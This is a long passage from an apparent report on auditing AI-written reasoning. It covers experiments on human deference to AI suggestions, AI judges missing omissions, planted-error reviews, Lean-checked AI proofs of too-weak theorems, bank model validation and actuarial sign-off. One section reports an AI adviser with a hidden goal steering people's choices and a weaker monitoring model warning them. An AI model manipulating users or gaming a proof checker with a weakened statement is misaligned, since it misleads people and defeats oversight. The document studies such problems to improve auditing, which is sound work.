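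*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct; 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions carried no written argument, so the experiment measured deference to a machine more than how well radiologists judge its reasoning.

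Professionals can do better when an error contradicts something they can look up. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes a trial in which six doctors wrote discharge notes from AI drafts. One of the 50 drafts recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed them, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. A careful reader with the patient's record should catch this kind of error, but one example is too few to estimate how often doctors do.

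Anyone can search for a court case to check whether an AI system invented it. Yet Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number is growing each year. Some came from people who represented themselves. These filings show that an easy check doesn't help if people don't perform it, but the count doesn't measure lawyers' skill because it leaves out any fabrications they caught before filing.

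### Errors that leave nothing to read

Omissions are harder to catch than fabrications, as they were in the sweeps of the OpenAI agents' transcripts. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that a reviewer would have to redo the work the tool was meant to do to find an authority or a fact missing from an AI-drafted legal document.

AI reviewers also struggle to notice omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made pairs of clinical notes, one accurate and one with a single fault, and had AI judges score each note against a transcript of the consultation. When the fault was an addition or alteration, the judges scored the faulty note lower in roughly 79–94% of pairs, depending on the judge's setup. When the fault was an omission, they did so in 50–63% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

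Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript, then looked for each one in the note. Rewording the question or taking several votes didn't produce usable detection. The better of two versions of the listing method flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. The detection rate is still low, but the method carries over easily to other arguments. Before opening the AI's argument, the insurer's auditor could list what any adequate reserve estimate must address, such as changes in settlement speed and unusually large claims. This would take some of the work of redoing the estimate, but much less than all of it.

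### Faults planted in research papers

Journal reviewers resemble AI reasoning auditors more than most of these participants do. They know the field, they read a complete argument of several thousand words, and an editor acts on their verdict. Since the 1990s, medical journals have tested reviewers by planting errors in manuscripts.

In 1998, Godlee, Gale and Martyn reported a trial in which the British Medical Journal sent 420 reviewers a paper with eight deliberate weaknesses. The 221 who returned a review mentioned two of the eight on average. Neither hiding the names of the paper's authors from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference to that number.

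*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger trial, in which 607 BMJ reviewers each received three papers containing nine major errors apiece. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Between the first and second papers, some reviewers attended a workshop or worked through a self-teaching package. These trained reviewers found about three errors in the second paper, while untrained reviewers found 2.1. Six months later, the difference was no longer apparent. So a short course probably won't make a subject expert a reliable auditor, at least without continued practice.

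A low detection rate does less harm when an argument is full of mistakes, because a reviewer who finds three of nine major errors already has good reason to reject the paper. It does much more harm when only one step, such as step 17, is wrong. A reviewer with a 29% chance of finding any given error would miss that step 71% of the time. Three reviewers working separately would all miss it about 36% of the time, and more often if it was the kind of error that reviewers generally overlook.

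AI reviewers have scored higher on tests of this type. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 of them and the worst found 30. Together the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which matter a lot to anyone who has to read the output. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that an AI checker found 60% of 90 mistakes planted in AI research papers. Human researchers confirmed 263 (83%) of the 316 mistakes that the checker flagged in a separate set of published papers.

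These figures make it hard to justify an audit in which people look for errors without machine help, though they don't prove that AI systems review better than the BMJ's reviewers did, because the papers and the errors were different. Each system found errors that others missed, which suggests that auditors should use several different ones.

Every such rate depends on which errors the experimenter chooses. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) prepared a test in which machine-learning specialists looked for 36 errors in a paper written by AI agents, with the code available to check against. It first excluded errors that would be almost impossible to find in the time allowed, such as small changes to a number within its margin of error. This is sensible for comparing two groups of reviewers, but a reviewer who found 80% of the remaining errors would probably find a smaller share of all the errors in a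 real paper.

### Length, expertise and persuasion

The debate experiments and those of Recchia and colleagues mostly test how readily a wrong argument persuades someone who can't easily check it. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a more hostile case. In their experiment, 120 people talked with an AI adviser before making decisions such as whom to hire or where to invest. When the adviser had a hidden goal, people made the choice that served that goal 65.4% of the time. This fell to 30.4% when a second, weaker AI system watched the conversation and privately warned them about manipulation. The warnings also made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to follow an honest adviser. An auditor who reads a finished report may be under less pressure than someone talking with the system that is trying to steer them, but the experiment didn't test that.

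The evidence on expertise comes from the studies of dermatologists, radiologists and journal reviewers. More experienced radiologists deferred less to wrong suggestions, and specialist knowledge let many of the dermatologists keep a right answer, but neither was enough to make review reliable in those groups.

None of these experiments gave some reviewers a short version of an argument and others a long version with the same flaw, so nobody knows how quickly detection falls as arguments get longer. The BMJ's reviewers read the longest texts and found fewer than a third of the major errors, but those errors were also of a different kind from the ones in the shorter tests.

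None of these experiments resembles a full audit, which would give qualified people a long AI argument, the transcript behind it and several days to judge whether a particular decision could safely rest on the conclusion. The test in *DiscoveryAgent* comes closest, but its errors were deliberate alterations to a finished paper. A model's own mistakes may be harder to spot, because the model then builds the rest of the argument around them.

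None of these experimenters tested whether reviewers notice when ten defensible choices all lean the same way, the pattern that would worry the insurer most. The usual planted-error test can't measure this, because no single step is wrong. An experimenter could take a sound reserve estimate, shift ten of its assumptions in the same direction while keeping each within the accepted range, and count how many actuaries object to the total.

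## Expert and computer checking of AI-written proofs

Journal reviewers miss most of the errors planted in a paper, but in mathematics a computer program can check every step of an argument and reject it if any step fails. AI systems now write proofs so long that only a program could check them. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) puts the November 2026 proof of that hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, at 17.4 million lines of code. At ten lines a minute, one person would need more than 14 working years to read it.

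### How a proof checker works

That proof is written in Lean, which comes with a small checking program called the kernel. Suppose an author wants to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even. The author first defines an even number as twice some whole number, then states the claim that if a and b are even, then a + b is even. The proof starts from the definition. Since a and b are even, a equals 2m and b equals 2n for some whole numbers m and n. So a + b equals 2m + 2n. By an arithmetic rule already in Lean's library, this equals 2(m + n), which is twice a whole number, as the definition requires.

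At each step, Lean's kernel applies the rule or earlier theorem that the author invokes and compares the result with what the author wrote. If they differ anywhere, Lean rejects the proof. The kernel doesn't have to find proofs, so it can be small enough for experts to inspect closely. It applies the same rules to every line, no matter how long the proof is or who wrote it.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician's guide to such claims. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error, a kind of mistake that Lean's kernel would have caught.

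A reviewer still can't take the words "checked in Lean" on trust. Lean has had at least one soundness bug, a fault in the checker that could let a false statement through. An author can also add an unproved assumption or leave a marked gap where a proof should be, so the reviewer has to look for those and run the check personally. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory. The author declined to make any claim about the proof until Lean had processed and accepted all of the code, which took a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory that Anthropic provided.

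### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the statement means what people take it to mean. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) illustrates this with a small example built from Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. One way to write that the primes p and q add up to n is p + q − n = 0. But Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and subtraction between them stops there, so 6 − 20 is 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the equation for 20 and for every other even number from 6 upwards, and the "proof" needs no other pair.

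All six kernel checks accepted the proof. Karazoupis then tested the pair on 999,998 even numbers with exact arithmetic, and it was right only for the number 6. The kernels were correct to accept the proof, because it was a valid proof of a trivial statement.

Mistakes that make a statement too strong do less harm. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that fails to exclude zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false, so no proof of it will compile and the author will soon notice. A statement that is too weak gives no such warning, because it is easier to prove than the real theorem. A careless author can produce one, and so can an AI system trained with rewards for getting proofs accepted.

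A mathematician who knows Lean can spot the missing zero by reading two lines. But other statements depend on long definitions that Lean's trusted library doesn't yet contain. The company Axiom Math has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. The strongest evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof compiled, because the theorem would be false if the list were missing a group. But the proof could still compile if a definition were so loose that it let in groups that don't belong.

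A simpler mismatch occurs when the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. This is true of about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that come with Lean code, though OpenAI never claimed otherwise. One of these papers resolves a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. A reader who assumed that a paper's Lean code covered its main theorem would overestimate what the computer had checked about one time in eight.

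### The Yang–Mills committee

Five physicists had to judge a much harder statement in the autumn of 2026. 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) dates Yang–Mills theories to 1954, and physicists use one of them to describe the strong nuclear force. They had calculated with it for decades without a proof that the quantum theory is mathematically well defined. On October 26, OpenAI announced a computer-checked AI proof that it is. Such a proof is half of what one of the Millennium Prize problems requires.

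OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of Michael Douglas, David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Gross, the chair, shared a Nobel Prize for work on the strong force, and Jaffe co-wrote the official description of the prize problem. The Lean kernel had already verified that the steps were valid. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, describe the hard question as "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". In early November, Douglas and colleagues were comparing the Lean code's definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal proof with the informal one.

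The committee found that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its own claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. A programmer who knew no physics could have compiled the code without noticing the problem. The insurer's auditor would face the same kind of fault in an argument that proved only that the reserves cover the average outcome.

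The committee also found that the proof does not properly credit the earlier work its construction builds on. The kernel could not have found this, because a formal proof is valid with or without citations. Identifying sources is fair to earlier researchers, and it also helps an auditor judge whether two matching results are independent. Suppose the AI system's figure for repair costs agrees with the insurer's own forecast. The agreement is reassuring only if the system worked out its figure from garage invoices rather than copying it from the forecast.

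At first only the five physicists could read the proof. Lausson (2026), in *« Aucune raison scientifique de retarder » la preuve*, reported that nine mathematicians, whose advice OpenAI had followed in its earlier October release, asked the company to publish without delay. The next day, Lausson (2026), in *1 147 pages d'une complexité « redoutable »*, reported that the committee refused to release the 1,147 pages until it was sure they were right. The proof began to appear on November 10, with part still missing. On November 25, Douglas and colleagues released everything else they had from OpenAI, marked it as unassessed, and listed the known problems.

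They still argued for a short, fixed delay in such cases, so that a proof can be published with an account of what it does and does not establish. The faults they found support this, because other readers would otherwise have started from a theorem weaker than the one announced. The mathematicians also had a point, since a company had chosen the only five people who could look for faults. A fixed deadline would largely address both concerns. The committee conceded that a group should not set the release policy it applies, and proposed that physicists settle the policy through a professional society.

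### Why people still read a proof that a computer has checked

In November, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026). The conjecture implies that for yes-or-no questions about random data, a quantum computer usually can't find the answer with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. PSI's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *PSI称用Anthropic未公开模型3天证明量子计算重要猜想* (2026), AI wrote the mathematical statements, the Lean proof and the first draft of the paper. One named person, PSI's David Turturean, reviewed the paper and is responsible for its correctness.

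When the same system writes both the theorem and the proof, someone else needs to read the theorem. According to InternetUA's *ШІ за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026), a Ukrainian report, Jim Halverson checked the AI's proof and the physicist Phiala Shanahan examined its Lean version. Halverson had also helped lead the project, so the more independent reading came from four researchers who had earlier proved a special case and received no payment from PSI or Anthropic. Their paper, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), reorganises the argument around four main steps, shows how each connects to earlier research, and accepts a weaker numerical bound to make the ideas clearer.

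Scott Aaronson, one of the two computer scientists behind the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, had not yet understood the AI-written proof of it when he wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). He gives two reasons for believing the proof: it has a Lean certificate, and human experts have gone over it and understood it. These checks work well together because they tend to miss different errors. Experts can notice that the formal statement is the wrong one, which Lean's proof-checking kernel can't detect, and the kernel can catch bad steps that people often overlook.

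Blanc and colleagues used Anthropic's public models to help them understand a proof from another Anthropic model. A similar arrangement was a serious weakness in the inquiry into OpenAI's agents, where the reassuring findings depended on the model's honesty. The arrangement matters much less here because the kernel's check of the proof doesn't depend on any model.

Some proofs have a certificate but are not yet understood by any human. The day after OpenAI's October release, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans had apparently understood almost none of its proofs so far. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years on one of the problems, found much of the AI-written paper on it unclear, with many references to earlier work and little explanation of them. A certificate is enough to show that such a theorem is true, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know what follows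 from the theorem or how far the method extends.

People can also draw the wrong conclusion from a correct theorem. After PSI's announcement, one computer scientist told 137,000 followers that the dream of quantum supremacy, in which quantum computers far outperform ordinary ones, was dead. As Aaronson points out, the proof rules out only one kind of advantage, which he had already conjectured did not exist. It doesn't affect the quantum methods for factoring large numbers or simulating chemistry. In an audit this would be a failure of fitness, and the auditor would have to understand the theorem to notice it.

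### When the answer key is wrong

Examiners in most fields have no proof-checking kernel, so they compare answers with a key. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from experts in theoretical physics. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. Every problem had a definite answer that was hard to guess, and the graders turned formulas into numbers to compare them directly. The best AI agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 of the 50 right at an average cost of under $3 per problem.

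Astra's score was lower at first because the graders had marked several more answers wrong. When they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions, and in each case Astra's answer matched the corrected solution. Two other questions left a convention open, so the graders expanded the answer key to accept the choices the agents had made.

If an answer key contains errors, it will mark some of an auditor's correct verdicts wrong, and this will affect the best auditors most. Suppose the key is wrong about 8% of the arguments in a test, each verdict is either "sound" or "unsound", and the auditor's errors are unrelated to the key's. An auditor who is right 70% of the time will disagree with the key on about a third of the arguments, and the key will be wrong in about one in six of those disagreements. An auditor who is right 98% of the time will disagree on about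 10%, and the key will be wrong in about four out of five. The second auditor would score about 90%, while one who made exactly the same mistakes as the key would score 100%.

An examiner should therefore have someone other than the key's author review the auditor's disagreements with the key. The examiner also needs the auditor's reasons, because an auditor can reject a bad argument for a bad reason. Chandra and colleagues graded only final answers, so they couldn't detect this. Reviewing disagreements also misses arguments for which the auditor's answer and the key are both wrong, but rechecking a sample of the agreements would catch some of these.

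A planted-error test avoids part of the problem because the examiner knows what the planted fault is. But the original document may already contain other faults, and an auditor who finds one will appear to have raised a false alarm unless the examiner investigates it.

### What a proof checker could do for the insurer

Chandra and colleagues observe that in physics, a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in the work. Someone first has to construct a theory, choose the right question to ask of it and turn that question into a calculation. The insurer's argument also mixes checkable calculations with choices that no program can confirm.

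An author could write the calculations in Lean, including the projection of unpaid claims and the final sum of $480 million, but redoing the arithmetic in an ordinary program would take much less work and catch nearly as many errors. The author could also formalise a rule with precise terms. If a regulation required reserves of at least 1.05 times the estimate, Lean's kernel could confirm that $500 million falls short of the $504 million minimum. Someone would still have to compare the formal rule with the legal text, and words such as "adequate" and "reasonable" have no agreed formal definition.

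The proof would not cover the evidence or the assumptions about the world. Lean could confirm that ten years of claims records add up to a certain total, but not that the records are complete. It would also accept the false assumption at step 17 about how quickly claims settle.

Formalisation would require the author to write that assumption down. The theorem would be that if claims settle at the past pace, if repair costs rise by a given percentage a year, and so on, then outstanding claims will cost about $480 million. The kernel would reject any step that relied on an unlisted assumption. The auditor would therefore have a complete list to investigate, including all ten choices that shift the total in the same direction, and could change each one to see how much the total changes. Someone who knows the business would still have to decide which values are reasonable.

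## Bank model validators

Large banks already employ model validators to challenge the values that their colleagues put into a calculation. A bank uses quantitative models to decide who gets a loan, how much to set aside for losses and how much risk its traders may take. Validators test whether each model is sound and fit for its use. Some work in a separate team at the bank and others for outside firms. The insurer's auditor could borrow many of their methods, but validators developed them for models that a bank runs thousands of times, and the insurer has a single argument.

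### What a validator does to a credit model

Suppose a bank's developers build a model to estimate the chance that an applicant for a personal loan will default within a year. They fit it to loans the bank made between 2021 and 2023.

The validator starts with the model's concept and assumptions. The bank has repayment records only for people it lent to, so the model may misjudge the kind of applicant the bank used to refuse. Unemployment may also have been unusually low in the years the data covers. The validator asks why the developers chose these variables and those years, and may build a simpler model to see where their predictions differ.

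The validator next checks the data and the code by tracing a sample of records back to the original applications and rebuilding part of the calculation separately. The tracing could reveal, for example, that one branch entered monthly incomes in a field meant for annual ones.

Then the validator compares forecasts with outcomes. Suppose the model predicted that 600 of 20,000 borrowers would default, and 840 did. If defaults were independent, chance would typically move the total by about 24 either way, so it would not explain an excess of 240. A recession could, because it pushes many borrowers into default together. The validator also checks whether the borrowers whom the model rated riskiest defaulted most often. If they did, the developers may only need to raise all the estimates; otherwise, they may have to rebuild the model.

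The validator's work continues once the model is in use. If the bank starts using it to set credit card limits, the earlier tests don't cover that new use. US bank supervisors describe all these steps in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), under the headings of conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. In most cases, they expect a bank to validate a model before first using it. If a bank can't wait, it can limit the model's use or watch its performance more closely.

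At the end, the validator writes a report listing each finding and its severity. If the bank's policy gives them the power, validators can respond to a serious finding by restricting the model to small loans, sending it back to the developers or blocking it. Many banks seem reluctant to block a model. In a survey by the trade association ProSight (2026), only 40% of respondents said their bank would stop using a model over a sufficiently severe problem until it was fixed.

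### Effective challenge

Supervisors use the term "effective challenge" for critical analysis by objective experts who assess a model's risks and bring about the changes it needs. This requires expertise, independence, and enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed. A validator without the expertise wouldn't realise that leaving out refused applicants matters, and one whose bonus depended on the volume of lending might realise it but keep quiet. A validator without standing could report the problem, but the bank might still launch the model unchanged.

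The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on examining credit scoring models in 1997. In April 2011, the OCC and the Federal Reserve published general guidance for all models, usually called SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, which the OCC published with its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026).

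The agencies now put less emphasis on independence. In 2011 they listed incentives, competence and influence as the ingredients of effective challenge, and argued that incentives are stronger when the challengers are separate from the developers. They now write that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, not on how the bank organises its risk function. They still ask banks to deal with conflicts of interest between developers and validators.

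Most banks had separated the two groups by then. The Risk Management Association, a bankers' trade body, surveyed 100 senior risk managers and reported that 85% of institutions kept validation within an independent control group, up from 64% in 2022 (RMA, 2024).

The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. A validator who wants to delay a profitable model therefore has to persuade the bank that the model is dangerous, rather than just cite the guidance.

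### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase had a separate review group with the authority to reject models, and in January 2012 that group approved a bad one. The bank then lost at least $6.2 billion that year on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. Traders in the London arm of its Chief Investment Office had built positions so large that other traders nicknamed one of the team the London Whale.

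The office had a limit on its value at risk, an estimate of the loss it should not exceed on 95 of 100 trading days. According to the case study *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*, the office broke this limit four days in a row in January 2012. On January 30 it switched to a new model, and its measured risk immediately fell by about half, although the traders' positions were as risky as before.

The new model had suited the people it was supposed to restrain. Analysts had concluded that the old model overstated the risk, according to a passage from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) reproduced in Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013). When the office breached its risk limits, the bank also largely ignored the breaches or ended them by raising the limit.

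JPMorgan Chase set up a task force to investigate, and in its *CIO Task Force Update* (July 2012) the bank conceded that scrutiny had not kept pace with the portfolio. The full report, published in January 2013, explained how the model had passed review. The modeller had never built a value-at-risk model before and reported to the trading side. The bank's Model Review Group, which was outside the investment office, examined the method and limited back-tests, which compared the model's estimates with past results. The office lacked the historical data for more extensive tests, and the reviewers didn't object.

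The reviewers did notice that staff ran the model by copying data by hand between spreadsheets, which they called "error prone". They approved the model anyway, with an action plan that required the investment office to automate the calculation. The task force found that the reviewers had no basis for believing the office could do this in time, and that nobody followed up. The office never automated the calculation. The task force also found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried under pressure from the office, and that this may have made them more willing to overlook the operational problems.

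The bank found the worst spreadsheet error only after it had decided to go back to the old model in May. The model needed the percentage change in certain rates, including the rate at which the market expected companies to default. The modeller had meant to divide each change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. If a rate rose from 2.0% to 2.2%, the spreadsheet should have divided the 0.2-point change by the average, 2.1, to get about 9.5%. Instead it divided by the sum, 4.2, and got about 4.8%. Because the sum of two numbers is twice their average, the error halved every calculated change and made the market look half as volatile.

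The task force couldn't establish how much of the fall in measured risk came from this error, because it didn't know whether the error affected every position. In total, the bank had understated the office's average value at risk for the first quarter by almost half, reporting $67 million in April and correcting it to $129 million in May.

A reviewer who recalculated one row by hand would have found the error if it was already there, but staff kept changing formulas after the approval, so it may have appeared later. Either way, the reviewers had examined the method much more closely than the spreadsheet that implemented it. An AI system can make the same kind of mistake by describing the right formula in its argument and running a different one in its code. The insurer's auditor would catch this only by reading the calculations in the transcript and redoing a few of them.

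Another of the bank's risk models put the office's possible losses at $6.3 billion, according to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a summary of the Senate report. A risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage". The two models measured risk over different periods, so their estimates did not have to match, and this one came so close to the actual loss partly by luck. But someone should at least have investigated why the second model's estimate was so much larger.

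The reviewers had enough expertise to spot the weak point, and on paper they had independence and the authority to refuse. But they were unwilling to use that authority against an office that wanted an answer quickly. This supports the agencies' current view that a separate team does not guarantee a rigorous review. The office also let a modeller who reported to the trading side operate the model day to day, so the case doesn't show that separation is unnecessary.

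The episode also shows why an auditor should look at when a change is made and which way it moves the result. There were technical arguments for the new method, but it arrived just as the office was over its limit, and it moved the number the way the office wanted. If the insurer's AI system switched to a new method of projecting repair costs in the same quarter that the old one showed a shortfall, the auditor would have good reason to run both.

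### Generative AI and the guidance

The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving", so banks have to decide for themselves how to control such systems. Even without that exclusion, the guidance would not cover much of the insurer's argument, because it defines models as only complex quantitative methods that turn data into estimates. The projection of claims costs might count as a model, but the prose that justifies its assumptions would not.

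In April the agencies said they planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026), a list that runs to December 2, contains no such request. The agencies had asked similar questions in 2021, when the FDIC and four other regulators requested comments on how financial institutions used and controlled AI. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that examiners had begun to raise the subject during routine bank examinations.

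On November 4, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for AI, which it now calls "super intelligence", following an executive order. The OCC (2026) suggests that a bank classify each use by the consequences of failure, how much authority it gives the system and how closely people oversee it, more than by how advanced the technology is. For example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Uses with more serious consequences may warrant more independent validation.

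This is a sensible way to decide which AI arguments need an audit, but it puts little pressure on banks. The framework sets no requirements or supervisory expectations for them, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to the law firm's summary, some principles from model validation may be useful, but a bank can adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work to each use.

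Banks had begun to treat AI separately before the agencies excluded it. In ProSight's survey, which predates the April guidance, 59% of respondents said their institutions listed AI systems in a separate inventory, compared with 14% in 2025. ProSight's published summary gives no sample size, and a different mix of banks may account for part of the increase.

Which inventory a bank puts an AI system in appears to affect how much testing it gets. Eighty-seven percent of respondents said their institutions at least sometimes validate AI systems classified as models, while 42% said their institutions never validate those in a separate AI inventory. Some of the systems in the separate inventory probably do less important work, so the comparison doesn't prove that reclassifying a system reduces scrutiny, but it is a reason for a bank's validators to ask who classified a system.

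Banks mostly rely on people to check what AI produces. In the same survey, 71% of respondents named human review as a way of controlling AI, 22% named tests of whether outputs were reasonable, and 10% named tests of how often the system made things up. The experiments on dermatologists and radiologists suggest that relying on human review is risky unless someone measures how many errors the reviewers catch. *Model Risk Benchmarking* (2026), a Risk.net study of 44 banks, found that few banks formally measure this.

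Risk.net also found that banks are automating their tests of generative AI, in some cases by having one language model grade another's answers. Few banks let the AI grader approve a system without a person's agreement. That caution is justified while banks don't know which errors the grader misses, but a person who accepts its grades without checking them adds little.

Validators also have limited influence over the companies that supply their models. Only 2% of ProSight's respondents said that vendors explain the hidden parts of their products very or extremely well, and 96% said that their institution had not ended any vendor relationships over such deficiencies in the past three years. A bank's validator may have the authority to make a colleague rewrite a model, but not to make an AI developer change one or disclose how it works.

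### The validation workforce

The number of models varies widely between banks. RMA's 2024 survey found a mean of 175 quantitative models per bank, though the largest banks raise that average. In Risk.net's 2026 study, some banks had between 25 and 74 models, while one of the largest US banks had between 2,500 and 4,999.

The best evidence on the ratio of model developers to validators comes from RMA's *The Risk Management Association Survey of Model Risk Management* (2023), which covered 53 firms from September 2022. The median firm had two developers for every validator, and the ratio ranged from one to 2.6 across groups of banks of different sizes. Banks therefore assign substantial staff to checking models compared with building them.

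Even so, validators say there are too few of them. In RMA's 2024 survey, banks with more than $250 billion in assets had an average of 115 internal model validators and wanted 18 more, which put them about a seventh below the number they considered ideal. Of all respondents, 69% named cost as an obstacle to expanding validation and 56% named talent. ProSight found shortages at banks of all sizes in 2026, and Risk.net found that validators were taking on more AI work without more resources.

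An AI system upsets the ratio of developers to validators because it can write arguments far faster than a developer can build models. If a bank's developers used AI to produce five times as much work, and the number and speed of its validators stayed the same, each piece would get a fifth of the attention.

There is no licence for validators. The agencies ask for technical knowledge and modelling expertise but don't name a degree or an examination. They hold the bank responsible, whereas an actuary personally signs an opinion on an insurer's reserves. Banks often recruit people with graduate degrees in subjects such as statistics, economics or physics. The published survey results cover head counts but not qualifications, training or pay, so they don't show what it takes to produce a good validator. RMA reported in 2024 that people with quantitative skills were in high demand and that even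 fully staffed teams had gaps in their knowledge. This suggests that a bigger budget alone wouldn't get a new profession of AI auditors the skills it needs, and that banks would compete for the same recruits.

### Which steps carry over to a single argument

AI reasoning auditors could review concepts and assumptions almost exactly as bank model validators do. The insurer's auditor can ask why the AI system assumed that claims settle at the usual pace, what evidence supports this and how much the total changes if it is wrong. The auditor can also compare the result with a separate estimate, which validators call benchmarking. A large difference helps the auditor decide where to look, though it doesn't show which estimate is wrong. Benchmarking may be the best defence against ten choices that all push the total in the same direction.

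Tests of data and code also carry over to AI reasoning audits if the auditor gets the whole transcript. An auditor who sees only the forty written steps is like a reviewer who approves a method without opening the spreadsheet. Keeping the transcript has to become routine first. Risk.net found that a third of banks keep no logs for their generative AI models. An auditor who arrived at one of those banks after a bad decision might have nothing to examine.

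The comparison with outcomes loses most of its usefulness here. Some motor claims take years to settle, so the auditor can't wait to see what they cost. Even after they settle, one result is weak evidence of how reliable the AI system is. Suppose the auditor thinks it equally likely that the system's arguments are right 95% of the time or 85% of the time. If this argument turns out to be right, the probability of the 95% figure rises only from 50% to 53%. The agencies note that outcomes are a useful test of expert judgement when a model relies heavily on it. An argument in prose often relies on judgement even more, but the auditor usually has no series of outcomes to test it against.

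The auditor can still do part of this test by applying the same forty steps to the records as they stood three years ago and comparing the estimate with what the insurer has paid since. This would expose a method that has always produced low estimates, but not a backlog that began last spring. To detect the backlog, the auditor can test predictions about the near future. If the $480 million estimate implies that the insurer will pay $60 million next quarter, and it pays $45 million while the number of open claims grows, the auditor has reason to doubt the assumption at step 17 long before the last claim settles.

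Monitoring then means deciding in advance what would reopen the argument. The auditor could approve the reserves on condition that the insurer redo the estimate if average settlement time rises by more than a month. This takes little work and is useful, particularly if the insurer plans to reuse the argument next year. It needs a named person to track settlement time, since JPMorgan's reviewers also attached a condition to their approval and nobody checked whether it was met.

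Time is a greater obstacle. If a validator spends 200 hours on a credit model and the bank uses it for 20,000 loans, that is 36 seconds per loan. Spending 200 hours on one reserve argument checks only one decision. That may be worthwhile for $500 million of reserves but not for most of the other arguments the insurer's system writes in a year. Validators already give the most attention to the models with the most at stake, and an AI auditor would have to be at least as selective.

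The power to block matters even more for a single argument than for a model. A bank that finds a fault in a model after launch can limit the damage by not using it for new loans. Once an insurer has filed its reserves or bought another company based on an argument, the auditor has no later use to restrict. The auditor therefore has to give a verdict before the decision and have the power to delay that decision.

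## Actuaries who sign statutory opinions

Bank supervisors hold the bank responsible for its models, so no validator has to answer for a model in public, but insurance regulators want a named person to be accountable. In the United States, an insurer appoints an actuary, a specialist in estimating the cost of future claims, who gives the state regulator a signed opinion on the insurer's reserves each year. Of the older reviewing professions, actuaries do the work closest to auditing the forty-step argument.

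An actuary who signs carelessly can face a lawsuit or professional discipline, whereas an AI system can write the argument but has no career to lose. Under a model law drafted by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' joint body, appointed actuaries owe damages only to the insurer and the regulator unless they commit fraud or wilful misconduct. A policyholder generally can't sue over an honest mistake, and few individuals could cover a $31 million shortfall anyway. The signature is useful mainly because the actuary knows in advance that they will have to defend step 17, and can refuse to sign.

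A signature doesn't make the signer independent. The appointed actuary may be one of the insurer's own employees.

### One opinion, from the data to the signature

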